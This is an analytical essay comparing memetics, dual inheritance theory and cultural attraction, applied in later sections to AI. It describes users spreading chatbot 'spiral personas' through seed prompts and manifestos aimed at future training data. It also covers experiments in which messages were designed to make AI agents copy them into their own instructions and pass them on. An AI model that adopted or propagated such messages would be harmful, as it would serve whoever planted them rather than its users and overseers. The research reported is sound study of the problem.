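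Both processes seem to shape sharecropping contracts in Illinois, an example Henrich and Boyd take from a study by Young and Burke. Nearly all the contracts split the crop either evenly or two to one in the landowner's favour. Within a community, most people use the same ratio even though land quality varies a good deal. Attraction could explain why the ratios are simple numbers, since 1.38 to 3.13 would be hard to remember. It doesn't explain why neighbours agree on one of two equally simple ratios, but learning from the local majority would, as would a wish to avoid haggling.

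In a 2008 comment on Richerson and Boyd's book *Not by Genes Alone*, Sperber and Claidière agreed with its population thinking and accepted that following the majority or successful people can make up for poor individual copying. They objected that Richerson and Boyd treat learning mainly as a choice among variants, which people then preserve fairly well. In their example, a foreign stew becomes popular, but cooks hardly ever follow the recipe, and their changes tend to bring it closer to the local cuisine. Counting how many people adopted the stew would miss the main change, which is in the stew itself.

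They therefore proposed distinguishing biases that depend on the source from biases that depend on the content. The content biases would include the ways people transform what they learn. This is a sensible correction, because if a joke is slightly too hard to remember, some people will forget it and others will simplify it, and it would be artificial to treat these as unrelated.

Claidière and colleagues later placed the theories in three nested classes. The broadest class, evolutionary models, covers any population in which the frequencies of different types change over time. Some of these models are also selectional, and some selectional models are replicative, as memetics requires. Claidière and colleagues regard cultural attraction as always evolutionary but selectional only in certain circumstances. Henrich and Boyd's moon model describes one such circumstance, so the two sides disagree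 mostly about how common such cases are. Researchers cannot settle that with mathematics and would have to measure, for particular traditions, how often learners change a variant, in which direction, and whose version they adopt.

The dispute is still open. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) still distinguishes attraction theorists, who emphasise biased transformation, from followers of Boyd and Richerson, who emphasise selection. Jansson suggests that some attractors may be clusters of cultural traits that support one another, and that people may acquire some of their learning biases through childhood experience. The stew's attractor, for example, is the local cuisine, which the cooks learned from other people. Selective learning may have created the attractor that now changes the recipe, and in such cases it makes little sense to ask whether selection or transformation is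 responsible for stability.

### What would distinguish memetics from dual inheritance theory

If Darwinian models of culture work without replicators, memeticists need another reason to keep replicators. For Blackmore, the main difference from Boyd and Richerson is still who benefits from culture, since they think that genes keep it under loose control. She accepts that the earliest memes probably had to be useful, but thinks this has become less true over time. Her strongest case is still the witch persecutions, but birth control also directly opposes the interests of genes, and birth rates are falling in many countries where ideas about individual freedom and women's rights are displacing religious ones.

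But dual inheritance theorists have their own explanation of small families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* discusses a model in which Italian women learn from their peers how many children to want. For small families to replace large ones, women must be willing to adopt a preference for small families even when only a few of the people they know have it. Researchers could check this condition, which concerns a trait that reduces the number of children its carriers have.

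Boyd and Richerson also explain why evolution would leave people open to harmful ideas. Checking every idea for oneself takes time and can be dangerous, so it is usually better to copy successful people, even though they sometimes have harmful habits. A professor with no children may still pass on habits to hundreds of students. On this account, harmful ideas should spread most where people cannot easily check them, but a memeticist would expect the same.

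Memetics also predicts, according to Blackmore, an ever-growing flood of information. The amount of information has grown, but people's own purposes could explain this, as they could explain writing and computers, and in Henrich and Boyd's model of skill, larger populations accumulate improvements faster. The growth would favour memetics only if it continued where it served nobody's purposes. Junk mail is not an example, because it makes money for the people who send it.

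Part of the difficulty is that the word "replicator" has changed its meaning. Gil-White (2008), in *Let the meme be (a meme)*, argues that Dawkins originally meant something that makes nearly exact copies of itself, whereas Blackmore and Dennett apply the word to almost anything that can evolve by selection. Blackmore replies that Boyd and Richerson demand perfect copying, which even genes don't achieve. She is right that this is too much to ask, but if any copying good enough for cumulative evolution makes something a replicator, many of the variants in Boyd and Richerson's models qualify too, and memetics becomes very hard to tell apart from their theory. Neither the existence of harmful customs nor the growth of information distinguishes the two. This difficulty may be why Blackmore was still asking in 2019 whether any testable prediction did.

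### Why dual inheritance theorists had more to test

Chvaja traces the memeticists' difficulties to the reason Dawkins invented memes. *The Selfish Gene* popularised the biologist George Williams's argument that natural selection acts on genes and rarely on groups. Dawkins introduced memes near the end of the book to show that replicators need not be made of DNA. According to Chvaja, Dawkins's followers inherited the belief that evolution requires discrete units, so they looked for them.

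Memeticists could not agree on where memes were to be found. In a later book, Aunger identified memes with the electrical states of neurons. William Benzon thought that memes were physical things such as pots, knives and written words, and that the ideas behind them were comparable to the bodies that genes build. It is hard to think of an experiment that would have settled the disagreement.

Blackmore rejects this history, saying that mostly the critics worried about units, while memeticists treated memes as abstract information. Chvaja's examples show that several memeticists worried about units too. But Blackmore and Dennett largely avoided the problem, so it can't be the whole reason that memetics produced so few tests. Chvaja also mentions that memeticists often published in popular books without peer review.

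Boyd and Richerson started with mathematical models of when learning from others is beneficial, and did not need to decide what a unit of culture was. Because they expected culture to be generally useful, they could predict how it would vary with people's circumstances. For example, genes for digesting milk in adulthood should be more common where people took up cattle farming earlier, and Chvaja reports that they are. If memes spread regardless of their usefulness, it is much harder to predict which customs will appear where.

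One of Boyd and Richerson's predictions concerned group selection. Memeticists had inherited Williams's arguments against it, which were that migration soon mixes the genes of neighbouring groups and that groups die out too rarely for selection among them to matter. Boyd and Richerson replied that newcomers adopt local customs, so groups can remain culturally different despite migration. A group can also disappear without anyone dying, if its members join a more successful one. For this process to spread customs such as cooperation, groups must break up fairly often, and their differences must last long enough to affect which groups survive.

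In 1995, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson tested how fast selection among groups could work, using data on how often culturally distinct groups in New Guinea had disappeared. They calculated that it would take about 500 to 1,000 years to have its effect. If groups had almost never disappeared, the answer could have been tens of thousands of years, too slow for the theory to explain most of human history. The process seems fast enough to have shaped long-lasting institutions, but too slow to explain customs that changed within a lifetime. The calculation does not show that group selection produced any particular custom in New Guinea.

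## What the objections imply for memetic claims about AI

Some writers now apply memetics to AI chatbots, which in some ways suit the theory better than people do. A chatbot can repeat a text exactly, and its conversations leave written records that researchers can compare. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) draws on hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands. Many of the users believed they had "awakened" a conscious being in a chatbot, and the characters they described were oddly alike. These characters, which Lopez called spiral personas, talked about spirals, recursion and consciousness, and encouraged their users to create more of them.

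Users helped the personas spread by posting "seeds" and "spores". A seed is a short prompt meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. A spore is a fuller record of one particular persona that lets a user revive it later or move it to another company's model. Users also posted long manifestos, many of them explicitly intended to get into the training data of future models. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced the kind of persona they were meant to.

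Lopez regarded the persona as the parasite. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay from early 2026, argues that the persona is only a symptom and that the replicator is the underlying pattern of text and ideas, which can exist in a model, in a person or on a web page. A persona that sincerely wishes its user well could therefore belong to a pattern that spreads by harming people. The essay applies a pure form of the meme's-eye view to make predictions, and it sets a date for checking them.

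### Four predictions about spiral personas

The predictions come from the biology of parasites. A parasite that spreads through close contact does badly if it disables its host too soon, whereas one that can survive outside its host can do more damage and still spread. By analogy, a persona that depends on a long private relationship should become fairly harmless, and one that gets its user to post constantly should become more harmful. A persona that spreads through training data could be more harmful still, because it needs its user only until they have uploaded a manifesto.

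The author's main prediction was that spiral personas would split into distinct strains, each suited to one route. For example, some would maintain long relationships while others would burn out quickly, and strains on Reddit would differ from strains on Discord. It would be evidence against strong selection if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, and against the comparison with parasites if individual personas kept using several routes at once.

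This prediction is informative because a rival explanation predicts something different. If the personas come mainly from the way one company trained one model, they should look alike and become rare when the company withdraws the model. In a comment on *Persona Parasitology*, one reader argued that they had become rare, since new cases seemed to have stopped appearing at scale after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind most of them, but the reader gave no figures. Checking the prediction properly would require a sample of personas from late 2026, including some from private conversations, which are hard to collect. The author allowed that strains might take longer to separate if the phenomenon stayed small, but accepted that parasitology would then be of little use for predicting what happened next.

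The other three predictions are weaker tests. One is that features that help a persona spread, such as asking for continued existence or distributing seeds, will last, while decorative ones such as spirals will drift or disappear. Under cultural attraction theory, spirals would last if models are drawn to them, whether or not they help the persona spread. The two theories differ here, but the author added that spirals might turn out to be useful, which would make their survival compatible with both.

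Another prediction is that subtler personas will appear within months if companies suppress the current ones. Users who want to keep their companions would also look for ways around the restrictions, so the author suggested checking whether the new forms seemed to come more from selection or from careful reasoning. The last prediction, made with the least confidence, is that there will be many harmless cases and some very harmful ones, with few in between. But dramatic cases attract much more notice than harmless ones, so a real gap in the middle would be hard to distinguish from a gap in the reporting.

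### Copied seeds and triggered personas

When someone copies a seed from Reddit and pastes it into a chatbot, the text meets all three of Sperber's conditions for replication. The post causes the pasted version, the two match, and the wording comes from the post. If people repost the seeds that work best, a seed is a replicator in the same way as Aunger's photocopied page.

It is less clear that the persona is one. The seed may only trigger a character that the model was already disposed to play, as one person's laugh triggers another's. Two users with no contact could then get the same persona because they used the same model.

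Much of Lopez's evidence fits this explanation. The vast majority of the cases started with GPT-4o, which was almost the only model that produced spiral personas without prompting. The sudden rise in early April 2025 came days after OpenAI updated the model on 27 March, and Lopez thought the update was the most likely cause. Lopez also linked the personas to the "spiritual bliss" state that some versions of Anthropic's Claude entered without a seed when two copies talked to each other.

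With spores, however, if a user moves a persona to another model and it keeps its name and history, those details must have come from the spore, because the second model had no other source for them. So a persona's details may be copied while the model reconstructs its general style. Lopez was unsure whether the personas had a "coherent shared ideology" or only similar themes. One test would be to give the same several seeds to each of several models. The results would favour copying if personas from the same seed resembled one another across models, and reconstruction if each model produced much the same persona from every seed.

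Sperber's third condition also applies differently to repetition and paraphrase. If a model repeats an unfamiliar message word for word, it must be taking the words from the message. A paraphrase combines information from the message with information from the model's training, and only an experiment can show how much comes from each.

### Messages in a chain of AI agents

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, ran experiments that come close to answering this. They gave messages to AI agents, models that can use tools and act without step-by-step instructions. The messages were intended to make each agent that accepted them pass them on.

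In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them started with a message. Several messages spread widely, but much of the spread came from the first agent writing to all the others, which is closer to broadcasting than to replication. When the first agent could write to only one other agent, which then had to pass the message on, far fewer agents adopted it.

The main experiment was a transmission chain, in which each participant passes on what the previous one produced. Two agents met and exchanged messages for up to ten turns each. The researchers then erased the conversation, leaving the second agent with only what it had written in its files, and paired that agent with a new one. Each such step is called a hop. If several agents had accepted the message, the researchers divided a fixed number of new meetings among them.

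The researchers had an AI model read the second agent's files and judge whether they would probably lead the agent to pass something on. Separately, they asked the agent questions designed to reveal whether it held the original belief, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. A message could therefore count as spreading even after its content had changed.

The results for many of the messages that promoted a belief favour reconstruction. Over ten hops, agents passed these messages on in their own words, and the belief faded while the rate of spread held up. In one chain, a message about the moral rights of AI lost its position on rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds. In another, a message promoting American dominance became one about the computer system the agents were running on. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, the content usually shifted towards something the agents found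 more acceptable, and it also blended with their default instructions to be helpful, much as Sperber and Claidière's foreign stew moved towards the local cuisine.

A memeticist could reply that the real meme was the habit of passing something on, which survived, but would need to have specified in advance which part of a message should last. Otherwise, the meme could be whatever survived, and no result could show that copying failed.

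The belief stayed mostly intact when agents passed on at least part of the text verbatim. Agents also usually copied verbatim from four other messages, which were requests to take a particular action. The average rate of spread for these four dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed about level. The first agent passed its message on in 61% of its meetings, and later agents that had added the message to their standing instructions did so in 55%. At that rate, a message would tend to spread through a population if each agent that carried it met at least two new ones. These results favour copying as the explanation, because the messages were new to the agents that repeated them.

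Whether an agent accepted a message depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the action messages even when they were in its own instructions, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune. The researchers then tried more than 150 further messages on Claude Haiku 4.5 with the warning in place, and none spread beyond one hop. Some warned agents persuaded the other agent to remove the message. Sperber and Atran would expect such selectiveness, but nothing in memetics would have let anyone predict which model would refuse.

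### Recurring themes and a small test of selection

Consciousness, resonance and similar themes kept appearing in the messages in these experiments, whether the messages were about whales or national supremacy. An AI model had written most of them, so the themes could have reflected that model's habits, or they could have become common because they helped messages spread. The researchers had the model write new messages and compared them with the ones that had spread well. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of the new messages and 99% of the successful ones. Language about resonance appeared in 29% of the new messages and 22% of the successful ones. Selection had made little difference to how common either was. Further tests suggested that the themes helped harmful messages somewhat, but that messages could spread without them.

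Most of the other models the researchers tried produced the same themes, with Llama 3.3 as the main exception. The themes' resemblance to spiral personas supports the objection that models can arrive at the same character without transmission between them. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, which for recent models may include posts about spiral personas. Some of what looks like a natural tendency may therefore come from earlier transmission, as the local cuisine does in the stew example.

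In a smaller test, Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the four action messages through 20 hops with 20 meetings at each. They deleted everything except the file containing each agent's standing instructions, to trace changes in a single text. All four messages reached the end. Two accumulated changes. In the other two, altered versions appeared but soon died out, and most surviving copies were identical to the original. The researchers then tested surviving versions in 50 new meetings each. For two of the four messages, altered versions spread better than the original.

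This is close to the case study that Edmonds wanted in 2002, with a recorded line of descent, fairly accurate copying and a measurable advantage. But the evidence is weak, because with 50 meetings and a success rate of around 55%, the typical error from chance alone is about 7 percentage points, and the best of several versions will often look better than it is. The agents also made some of the changes on purpose. If their edits tended to make the messages more persuasive, the improvement could have come from alteration during copying, which the second term of Price's equation measures, rather than from selection. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) separated selection from drift in very small models by comparing inherited content that affected reproduction, which adapted, with inherited content that did not, which drifted.

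### Agents on a social network

Because agents in a laboratory chain have little to do except talk to each other, Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for self-spreading messages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They started with about 1.4 million posts from before mid-March 2026 and discarded half because of a spam campaign. Among the rest, they found about 2,000 that looked like attempts to start something spreading.

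In almost every case, a few accounts had written most of the related posts. Nearly all of one message's success came from seven accounts that posted at regular intervals. Some other agents reposted it, but they stopped when the seven did, which suggests that agents were not picking it up from the reposts. A joke religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer, though people may have helped sustain it. The researchers also built a private copy of the site, where even messages that one agent reposted spread no further. Other posts on the site influenced what the agent wrote, which diluted the message too much for the next agent to repost it. These results favour neither copying nor reconstruction as an explanation of Moltbook, because there was hardly any sustained transmission to explain.

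Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked at ordinary posts on the same site. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they used software that scores similarity in meaning to compare that post with the agent's previous 20 posts or so and its next 20. If the agent had picked something up, its later posts should have been more similar to the one it commented on. On average they were not, which the researchers call "interaction without influence". The results were much the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

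Agents did not learn from their own successes either. Li and colleagues compared each agent's most and least popular posts and found that its later posts did not tend to become more like the popular ones. They concluded that what an agent writes about seems to depend on its underlying model or its initial instructions.

The study can't rule out rare cases of copying. An agent that repeated a slogan in only one post out of 20 would barely change the average, and agents may read many posts without commenting on them. But the study is evidence against the claim that agents routinely pick up ideas from one another. Under both memetics and dual inheritance theory, Moltbook could have an evolving culture only if they did.

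### Transmission through training data

Personas can also pass from one model to another through training data, without the two conversing. The best-known example is Sydney, a character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and became famous for its emotional outbursts. Microsoft soon changed the system so users could no longer reach it, but by then people had posted its conversations online, and journalists and bloggers had written about them. Companies later trained new models on this material.

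*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026) collects 4,536 animal stories from 12 models. Each model wrote some stories with no special instructions, some with the original Bing instructions and some with only the sentence "You are Sydney". Newer models can play the character from that sentence alone, so they must have learned about it from text. People wrote about Sydney so much partly because it was strange, so a feature of the persona affected how often its words were reproduced.

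It is harder to say whether the later models copied Sydney or rebuilt it. The original Sydney often repeated nearly identical phrases, probably because of a technical mistake in how Microsoft generated its text. Claude 4.5 Sonnet does not have this problem, but it repeated itself in a similar way when it played Sydney. If the habit came from Sydney's old conversations, it would resemble the useless actions that children copy from a demonstrator. But Milička and Bednářová give this as an illustration and did not count how often the model repeats itself when it is not playing Sydney. They also point out that the new character need not match the old one closely, because so much of the training text is commentary. Their collection shows that a persona can be transmitted, but so far it favours neither copying nor reconstruction.

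Sydney passed through only one or two generations of models. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, followed text through ten generations. Model collapse is the loss of variety that occurs when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote. The researchers trained a model on 50,000 passages, had it write 50,000 new ones, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those, and repeated the process. One series began with ordinary human writing and another with artificial text that followed completely regular rules.

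They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, where a higher score means more consistency.

| Generation | Starting from human writing | Starting from regular text |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The two series started 0.11 apart and ended 0.02 apart, although no text had passed between them. As in the story of the two villages, this favours reconstruction. Guo and colleagues interpret it as convergence on the tendencies the learner brings to the task, which mathematical models of repeated learning also predict. The language models' treatment of irregular verbs also supports this interpretation. By the third generation they were replacing rare forms such as "wrung" with "wringed", while the much more common "went" mostly survived to the tenth.

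Some of the convergence follows from the design, because every generation started from the same original model. Two sets of text can also have the same score and still differ in many ways. The experiments used small, older models.

Selection could still change the outcome. In another version of the experiment, a separate model scored each passage on how well it conveyed information, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring 70% for the next round of training. After ten generations, the consistency score was 0.48. When they kept a random 70% instead, it fell to 0.33, about the same as with no filter. So what happens to a persona in training data may depend as much on which texts developers keep as on what models tend to do with them.
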